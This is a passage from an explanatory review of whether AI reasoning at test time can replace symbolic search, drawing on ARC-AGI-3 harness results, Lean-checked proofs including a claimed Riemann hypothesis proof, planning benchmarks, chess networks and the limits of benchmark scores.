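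ARC Prize does not define "none", so the 96.7% does not establish The Next Web's conclusion that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. The Next Web treats "none" as a model with its reasoning turned off, but the "none" runs were the most expensive in both harnesses, so the model was still using a great deal of computation. If the setting turns off only the hidden reasoning, Astra could still have reasoned in its visible replies. This would also explain why "none" beat "low" in the standard harness, where visible notes carry over and hidden reasoning does not.

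At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96.0% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Little of this shows in the score, which is capped at 1.15, a level reached with about 7% fewer moves. ARC Prize found that models either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person.

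People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game across 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Shorthand, simulators and search programs

In the standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra carried from move to move. Much of what they contain is a compact code that the model made up while playing. In one game, coloured mechanisms grow and shrink, and Astra numbered them by colour. It wrote this plan:

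```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The line means to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to length 2, then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to length 1. Another note, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, records which cell to click for each operation. A note from a different game gives the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player is facing.

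Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes denser and more precise than those of other models, and describes them as a shorthand, not a full programming language. No software runs the notes, so Astra itself has to work out what `extend8 to3` will do to the grid.

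ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of the early outside teams that helped probe the benchmark for weaknesses. PRO-LONG gives the model an isolated sandbox where it can run its own code. Astra wrote tools there for each game, including programs that read the board, simulators of the game's rules, search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added a second for combat when it met the guards, and then a third that modelled moving patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the grid. This is explicit symbolic search, except that the model wrote the language, the rules and the search procedure during play. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

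### Harnesses built around a program of the game

Schema is built around such a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the work into two problems. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the effect of each action as an executable program, checks the program's predictions against the moves made so far, and uses the program to plan. When a prediction fails, it revises the program.

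With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning, so fixing the memory problem accounts for less than half of the gain. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98%. These figures are somewhat generous because Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, repeated any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort or a stronger model, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier, and anyone can study them. The organisers released a program that scores 100% by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a public score proves.

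Lehmann and colleagues repeated *Tycho* with GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 and found that these newer models no longer need a program of the game to reach this level. Such a program seems to help most when a language model cannot yet keep an accurate model of the game in text.

The 2026 competition tested this on hidden games with open-weight models, one graphics card, nine hours and no internet connection. Scores rose quickly here too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the winner of the first mid-season prize scored 1.21. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Frieder's agents had reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Alexis Fox and co-authors, including members of the Duke team, won first place in the competition for papers. Their method gives a model the complete record of what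 it saw and did and lets it search that record with code.

Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, is based on the view that models fail at seeing the games, not at planning. On the opening level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves without winning when it received the grid as numbers. It needed 12 to 24 with a picture, and 6 when it could also use a description of the layout and write search code in Python. People need about ten. With only one trial per condition, the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between the numeric grid and the picture is large enough to take seriously.

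Sarbloh uses ordinary code to find objects, enclosures and symmetries, and reports these to the model as facts. It labels as guesses the things it cannot compute, such as which object the player controls, and gives a test for each that takes one move. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. Frieder's agents used the same base model on the same hardware and scored more than four times as much, so better perception alone was not enough to match them.

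### Replacing the search or carrying it out

Astra's official runs are the best evidence so far that a network can do the work of symbolic search on unfamiliar problems. Neither harness supplied an interpreter, a planner or a library of operations. Astra could check a plan against exact rules only by playing it in the game, which used up moves. It beat the human median on 96% of the levels, so it cannot have tried out hundreds of plans in the game, and any search must have taken place in its own reasoning. Astra also invented its vocabulary as it played, and could make up a term for a rotating hub when it met one. FairlySymbolic failed on puzzles whose concepts its designers had left out of its language.

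The opposite reading starts from Astra's notes, which have the parts of a classical planner: a description of the state, rules for how actions change it and an ordered plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for neuro-symbolic AI for years, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) takes it as evidence that strong performance comes from building and manipulating symbolic models of the world. PRO-LONG partly supports him, because Astra wrote formal search programs once it could run them, but a harness designed for writing code encourages that.

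These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Marcus is describing how the model represents a game, while the case for replacement concerns what executes and checks the plan. A symbolic planner runs its rules exactly and would reject a plan that fails in its model of the game. In the official runs, nothing outside the network applied Astra's rules, so a mistake in working out the effect of `retract10 to2` would have gone unnoticed until the move was made. If symbolic search requires exact rules run outside the network, then Astra replaced it while still using something like symbolic notation.

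How much the notation contributed is less certain. In the standard harness, Astra's notes were its only memory of its own reasoning, so the 62.7% score must depend on them considerably. The adapter added 37 points by preserving hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, which might be the same shorthand, ordinary prose or something else. The organisers also acknowledge that a company's model could use its own tools behind the interface. If Astra had an interpreter there, the official runs would be much more like the PRO-LONG runs than they appear.

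## Mathematical proof, planning and chess

In mathematics, planning and chess, the rules are known in advance, unlike in an ARC puzzle, where the solver has to work out the rule. A program can decide exactly whether a proof step, a planned action or a chess move is allowed. The problems can still be novel, because a solution may need a combination of steps that nobody has tried. Fixed rules also make it easier to see which part of a system finds a solution and which part checks it.

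### Searching for proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A proof consists of instructions called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved. This proof shows that the sum of two even integers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
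```

The first two tactics unpack the assumptions into integers m and n with a = m + m and b = n + n. The last tactic supplies m + n as half of a + b and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, to check it. If the prover had supplied m instead, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have rejected the line.

Finding a proof is therefore a search through a tree of tactics, much like a search through programs. Enumeration is even less practical here because a tactic can contain any formula, and the goal contains nothing a simple enumerator could use to choose m + n.

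AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, uses a neural network to propose tactics and estimate how far each unfinished proof is from the end. A tree search extends the most promising branches, and Lean carries out every tactic. Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that the network trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from problems in ordinary language. Some of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated statement is still useful for training if the system can prove or disprove it. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also used test-time training, with a proof checker in place of example grids. It generated many variants of the problem, tried to prove them and updated its weights after each success.

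In AlphaGeometry 2, a symbolic engine derives every fact it can from a geometry diagram. If those facts do not include the conclusion, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram. The engine cannot try every possible extra point, because there are infinitely many places to put one.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, people first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved one problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof took three days to solve the other three. Neither solved the two combinatorics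 problems.

### Gold without a formal language

A year later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum notes that they read the problems and wrote their proofs in natural language, within the contest's time limits. Human experts then marked the proofs. No exact rule decided which argument to submit, so these systems did not use explicit symbolic search.

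Formal search also solved five of the six problems, using Aristotle, a system from the theorem-proving company Harmonic that searches for proofs in Lean. Writing proofs in prose removed the need to translate problems by hand and work in a formal language, but somebody has to read a prose proof to know whether it is right, whereas Lean checks formal proofs automatically.

The prose systems were also less dependable than a gold medal suggests. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave three of the 2025 problems a difficulty rating of 7, two a rating of 8, and the one that both systems missed a rating of 9. It ran the public version of Google's Deep Think ten times on each of two 2024 problems, rated 8 and 9, and the model failed every time. Ten failures on a problem are weak evidence about what more sampling could do, because a model with a 25% chance of success would fail ten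 times in a row about 6% of the time.

### Did Lean help to find the Riemann proof?

Olympiad problems have known answers, so a gold medal did not mean that AI would solve open questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). AI began to solve such questions in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists an OpenAI model's answer to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem in May, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and its release of hundreds of results in October.

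Some of these results are easy to check. In July, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. Anyone with computer algebra software can check the counterexample by expanding the determinant and confirming that the map sends two points to the same place. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

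The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the opposite case. It describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no written paper, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the proof at length. Although the proof arrived as code, the process he describes is reasoning about mathematical ideas, with no search through tactics. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a comparable setting for the real problem. The model for the argument was Stepanov's proof of an analogous statement about function fields, which depends on a notion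 of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, a construction from the theory of automorphic forms, and suggested that for a sum of length X the chain should have length √X. The Lean formalization came afterwards, and Alpöge writes that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments without assumptions".

Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that there was also a prose version, an AI-generated draft of 250,000 pages that Alpöge thought inappropriate to publish.

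The dates suggest that Lean may have played a larger part. Alpöge's timeline runs for 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, four days before the release. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes turning a known theorem about fluids into 414,000 lines of Lean in roughly 48 hours. At that rate, 17 million lines would take 82 days. Claude must have formalised many parts at once, formalised the early parts while it was still looking for the later ones, or both. If it formalised along the way, it would have found false intermediate claims through Lean before anything else depended on them.

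Formalising a proof can also involve small discoveries. A written proof skips steps, and a model translating it into Lean has to supply them, usually by trying tactics until Lean accepts one. The network chooses the candidates and Lean checks every step exactly, as in the loop that writes and runs programs. Sometimes the resulting Lean proof makes a different argument from the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof.

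Most likely, the main ideas came from informal reasoning by Alpöge and Claude, and Lean confirmed them and probably helped to fill in the details. Another of Claude's results is easier to classify because the formal proof came after the discovery. In August 2026, Claude proved a weaker result about the same function while working on the full hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two mathematicians then examined the argument while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version.

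The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem involved no new theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model wrote the proof in Lean by following an exposition that mathematicians published in 1995.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than those results of what a model can find unaided, although the problem was far harder.

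### What the checker contributed

Lean made other people believe the proof, which no amount of further reasoning by Claude could have done. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of the independent checks. The University of Waterloo's servers compiled all 175,187 files and listed the assumptions behind the five main theorems, which were only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof step, then replayed every file. A second kernel, which other programmers had written separately, then checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

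These checks establish that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the formal statement may still not mean what a mathematician thinks it means. This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of it, and two programs confirmed that the theorem matched that statement.

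Lean also made it possible to shorten the proof safely. By 25 November, a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, had passed the same kind of check. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which Claude and two other AI systems helped to write, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not yet prove any of them outright.

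### Searching for elliptic curves

The records for elliptic curves show a different division of labour. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians want its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. Drawing lines through known points produces others. The rank is the number of independent points from which this procedure can generate infinitely many others, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that raising the record from rank 28 to rank 29 took more than 18 years, until August 2024. In the summer of 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days.

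Elliptic curves of high rank are too rare to find by searching one curve at a time. Mathematicians start from a surface made up of infinitely many elliptic curves, one for each value of a parameter t, that share some independent points. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) describes the most productive one. Nearly every curve on it has rank at least 17, and one has rank at least 28. Before the summer of 2026, every known curve of rank above 24 came from this surface.

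A computer then goes through values of t in search of curves with extra points. Looking for the points directly is slow, so it first counts solutions modulo prime numbers. If N_p is the number of solutions modulo p, the original form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts that for a curve of rank r

∏ N_p / p ≈ C (log X)^r

where the product runs over the primes up to X and C depends on the curve. Curves with unusually many solutions modulo small primes are therefore good candidates. The computer drops the rest and searches for points only on the few that remain.

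Anyone can check exactly that the points satisfy the equation by substituting them into it. To show that the points are independent, one computes a number called the height pairing for each pair and confirms that the determinant of the resulting matrix is clearly not zero, which does not require its exact value.

In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Its coefficients have 71 and 106 digits, and *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 points. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) reports that Li and Ritik Jain had also found more curves of rank at least 31. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the technique behind the new records to work by Elkies in 2006.

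Bischoff reports that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt, but does not say how Claude organised the search. A chain of thought alone probably could not have done it, because counting solutions modulo thousands of primes for millions of curves takes far more arithmetic than a model can write out. The model can choose the surface, write the program and decide which candidates deserve more time. But in this problem, ordinary code still has to search a very large set of candidates with little structure to guide it.

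### Planners and their guarantees

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. In Blocksworld, the standard teaching example, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The arm can pick up a block only if it is empty and the block has nothing on top. Four blocks can form 73 arrangements, and ten blocks can form nearly 59 million.

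A classical planner searches these states by exact rules. Many use the A* algorithm, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the plan so far and h estimates the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, the first complete plan that A* selects is the cheapest one. The planner offers three guarantees: every plan it returns works, it will find a plan if one exists, and it can prove that none exists by exhausting the possibilities. The guarantees say nothing about time. Some problems need more steps or memory than any computer has, so in practice a planner can run out of either.

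PlanBench, a set of planning problems by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tests whether language models can plan without such a program. It includes a disguised version of Blocksworld that keeps the logic of the problem but replaces the names of actions and facts with arbitrary words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and stacking one block on another becomes "overcome". The renaming does not affect a planner, which never uses the meaning of the words.

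In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% when random strings of letters replaced the words. It solved about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The planner Fast Downward solved every problem in these sets, taking about a quarter of a second for each standard one. When the researchers gave o1-preview 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

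The gap narrowed within a year. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* compared three reasoning models with LAMA, a strong classical planner, on harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, though their performance dropped less than that of earlier models. Despite the similar scores, GPT-5 and LAMA can fail in different ways. LAMA fails by running out of time or memory, whereas a language model can return a plan that does not work.

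The models in that test are more than a year old, and their successors have made large gains on related tasks. To get its results on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules before it could plan under them, which seems harder than planning under disguised rules that the prompt spells out.

### Towers, rivers and output limits

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four similar puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain size and then failed almost completely. Near that point they also began to reason for less time. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had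 fundamental limitations in general reasoning.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author, raised two objections. First, some of the models had too few tokens to write out every move for the taller towers. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at around ten tokens per move, and some models had only 64,000. The models could write a short program that produces the moves, which shows that they knew the procedure. Second, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the study counted every answer to it as a failure.

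The second objection is correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases and found that models easily solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. The first objection explains only part of the result, because they also found that models still failed at about eight disks. That puzzle takes 255 moves, which fits easily within the limit.

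The Tower of Hanoi tests exact execution rather than search, because the procedure for solving it is well known. One mistake ruins a long list of moves, just as it can ruin a long chain of thought. Failures on the puzzle are therefore good evidence that models should hand long mechanical computations to a program, but poor evidence about whether models can find new solutions.

### Plans from a model, tests from a checker

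*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes a system like the loops that write and revise programs, except that the model writes a plan and separate programs check it, for example by simulating each action and confirming that its preconditions hold. The model can also help write the formal description of the problem, which a person then corrects. Any plan the system returns is correct as far as the checks go, even if the model understands nothing about planning.

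In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems alone and 82% of a smaller sample when a plan validator reported its errors for up to 15 rounds. With the same feedback, it solved only 10% of problems in the disguised version. As with programs, the validator cannot help if the model never comes close to a solution. The system therefore lacks a planner's guarantee of finding a plan if one exists. The same researchers found that a model criticising its own plans was a poor substitute for the validator, because it accepted wrong plans and invented faults in correct ones.

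In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had a language model write several Python functions that estimate the distance to the goal, the h in the formula above, and kept the one that did best on practice problems. With that function, an ordinary search algorithm solved more new problems from the same domain than it did with the best general-purpose estimates. The model writes the functions once per domain, and the search then runs without it. The search returns only plans that work, however bad the estimates are.

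### Chess without search

Chess programs have relied on search since the 1950s and now examine millions of continuations before each move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without searching ahead. The network estimates the probability of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, a level that few human players attain.

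The search had taken place earlier, when the researchers had Stockfish, a leading chess program, evaluate about 15 billion moves from ten million games. At 50 milliseconds per move, this took roughly 24 years of computation on one machine. By learning to predict Stockfish's evaluations, the network compressed the results of that search into its weights and could apply them to positions it had never seen, though it remained weaker than Stockfish.

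Such a network can look ahead as well as recognise familiar positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines it with search. They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly different position and measured how much its choice of move changed. The squares involved in the best move two turns later had an unusually large effect. A simple classifier could also predict that later move from the internal numbers alone, with 92% accuracy in positions where the network identified a single best line. The network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one within a single pass.

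A network cannot look further ahead on harder positions within a single pass, but a recurrent network can run the same layers again. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network forms a plan internally, extends it from both the boxes and the targets, and plays better when it gets extra computation before it moves. The extra test-time computation acted as a form of search, but in a game the network had trained on extensively.

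In Go, explicit search greatly improved a network's play even after the network had learned from the results of such searches for weeks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned entirely from its own games, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. At that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

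A network also needs search results to train on before it can absorb search. Every position in a new chess game may be unfamiliar, but Stockfish has already evaluated billions like it under the same rules. If the rules changed, a planner or a game-tree search could start as soon as it received the new ones, while the network's estimates would still be for the old game.

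## What benchmark scores do and do not establish

Arguments about whether test-time computation can replace symbolic search usually rest on an inference from a score. System X scored S on puzzles it had never seen, X relies on method M, so M is enough for novel reasoning. For GPT-6.2, the inference would be that the model scored 100% on unfamiliar games by reasoning in text, so reasoning in text can do a planner's work. It holds only under four conditions:

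- The tasks are novel relative to everything X trained on.
- X contains no hidden component of the other kind, such as a code interpreter inside a supposedly neural model.
- Rival methods had comparable resources.
- The score comes from M and not from another part of X, such as the way its software presents the grids.

If a condition fails, the score still stands, but something other than M may explain it.

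### Knowledge coverage and the colour code

Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task when they have learned enough about the field and the task gives feedback that a program can check. On this view, the models' successes in 2025 at olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2 depended on what they had already learned.

A hidden test set doesn't fully protect against this, because a model can be familiar with a kind of puzzle without having seen the particular one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could create that familiarity. A model invents puzzles in the ARC format and solves them, a program discards the wrong solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the right ones. After millions of puzzles, the training data is likely to include some very similar to a hidden one, so the model needs little or no adaptation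 to solve it. The organisers believe something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, incidentally or intentionally.

The evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test prompt contained arrays of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which is the correct ARC colour code. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model must have recognised the format. But the colour code is public, and a model could learn it from web pages and code about the puzzles without training on any synthetic puzzles. The observation therefore doesn't show that the model knew the rules of the hidden tasks. ARC Prize says it does not know how much familiarity with the format helps.

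Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, higher than the 2025 winner's private score. The network had read no web text, so nearly everything it knew presumably came from ARC-style puzzles. But covering the range of possible puzzles densely seems hard on a small budget. Nguyen and Trinh made 96,000 extra synthetic tasks, which did not raise their score. A large company could generate hundreds of times more.

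Scores on public tasks may also reflect exposure to those tasks in training. Rodionov points out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, so their training data may have included material about those games. Rodionov's agents did not receive the benchmark's name or the games' real identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks and responds.

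The usual reply is that official scores come from hidden tasks. ARC Prize says the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 "can't be memorized". Hiding the tasks does rule out recalling answers, most clearly for the private tasks.

People also bring prior knowledge. They have Core Knowledge, and those who have played video games will also expect levels and a character to control. The organisers say that human reasoning, unlike the models', is not bound to knowledge, but their human tests can't support that because the testers only faced puzzles made of familiar ideas. People do need far less practice, however. A tester may have seen a few dozen grid puzzles, whereas a model may have trained on millions. By Chollet's definition, a large difference in experience matters even when the scores are equal.

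### Using the same rule in five ways

Researchers can also test for shallow knowledge by changing the task, as the disguised version of Blocksworld does for planning. For ARC, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, kept each puzzle's rule and changed what the model had to do with it. On the recolour-and-shift puzzle, their five tests would look like this:

- Write a Python program that carries out the rule.
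- Look at five new pairs of grids and decide which of them follow the rule.
- Make up a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it, such as one where a cell has stayed yellow.
- Given an output grid, find an input that would produce it. Any colours will do here, since every coloured cell turns green.

The researchers tested five models from early 2026 on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, using a program to check every answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got the ordinary test right on 84% to 89% of the tasks, MiniMax M2.5 on 72.9% and Kimi K2.5 on 63.4%. But the models passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary test scores.

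Much of that gap could come from errors compounding across tests. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Models often contradicted their own rule even after stating it correctly as a program. GPT-5.4 also passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both, so it failed about a fifth of the tasks it passed in one run when it tried them in the other.

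A symbolic solver that has found the correct program could judge an input-output pair by running the program on the input and comparing the result with the given output. It could also make a new pair by running the program on any suitable grid. It would need more search only to repair a pair or to work backwards from an output. The standard ARC score counts only output grids, so it does not measure this advantage of having an explicit rule.

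Beger and colleagues also made 50 new puzzles by hand, and on these the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The drop reflects difficulty as well as novelty, so it is weaker evidence of contamination than it appears. The researchers place the new puzzles between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, while the public training tasks are probably the easiest in the series. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and they are older than those that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

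### What companies do not disclose

ARC Prize tests commercial models through the companies' interfaces, so it sees only the inputs and outputs. Between the two, a company could sample several answers and choose one by vote or with a judge model, which would raise the cost but leave the system neural. It could also run code or return error messages to the model, as Poetiq's solver does. The system would then be neuro-symbolic, even if the company didn't describe it that way.

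Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a system's design, as they did from o3's token counts, but not all of it. This may have become harder since then. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues expected general refinement loops to eventually move behind the companies' interfaces. Comparing a model alone with the same model in a loop would then no longer isolate the loop's effect, because the model "alone" may already contain one.

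Verification by the organisers makes a score more trustworthy, but it doesn't reveal what is inside the model. ARC Prize certifies a score only if it has run the system on hidden tasks itself. It has also appointed academics to audit its testing, including Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote *PotARCin*. Five AI companies help to pay for ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation states that their money does not influence its testing.

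Open weights reveal it to anyone who runs the model on their own machine, as with the DeepSeek model that scored high on ARC-AGI-1. But on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, every score above 11% in ARC Prize's table belongs to a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Systems that sound symbolic can contain neural parts too. Das and colleagues' symbolic hints, for example, came partly from o4-mini.

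### Budgets on different leaderboards

Nguyen and Trinh calculate how much text a competition entry can generate. On the contest's four graphics cards, Qwen3.8-27B generates about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in twelve hours. The 240 hidden tasks contain about 340 test inputs, which leaves 62,000 tokens for each, enough for one long attempt but not two.

In its larger setting in 2024, o3 generated nearly three times as much text for a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle as this entry could generate for all 240 of the harder puzzles.

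More computation has not always meant a much higher score. In 2024, ARC Prize ran a public leaderboard alongside its competition, with about a thousand times the compute budget, and was surprised that progress on the two stayed close. In 2026 the scores were much higher but again close. The competition winner scored 91.25% and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the leaderboard, though the hidden tasks were different.

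Symbolic solvers have run on far smaller budgets than o3. AlexNot could run for about 124 years on one puzzle for what o3 cost per task, and nobody knows what it would score. With 30 operations to choose from, 130 million times as much computation would let blind enumeration reach programs about five steps longer, which would help on some puzzles but not others.

Prices can also mislead. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 per task for o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. The price per task also leaves out training. They estimate that the 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%, and conclude that reasoning remains tied to knowledge.

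### High on ARC-AGI-2, near zero on ARC-AGI-3

A model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often does not predict its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even though both use the same Core Knowledge. This suggests that ARC-AGI-2 does not measure novel reasoning in general. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scores 60%, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3.

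ARC Prize's table has scores on both tests for 19 models that came out between July and November 2026.

| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Models | Lowest score on ARC-AGI-3 | Highest score on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 80% | 8 | 0.17% | 10.05% |
| 80% to 93% | 6 | 2.55% | 97.46% |
| Above 93% | 5 | 96.37% | 100.00% |

So the two scores are related, but in the middle group a high score on the puzzles says almost nothing about the games.

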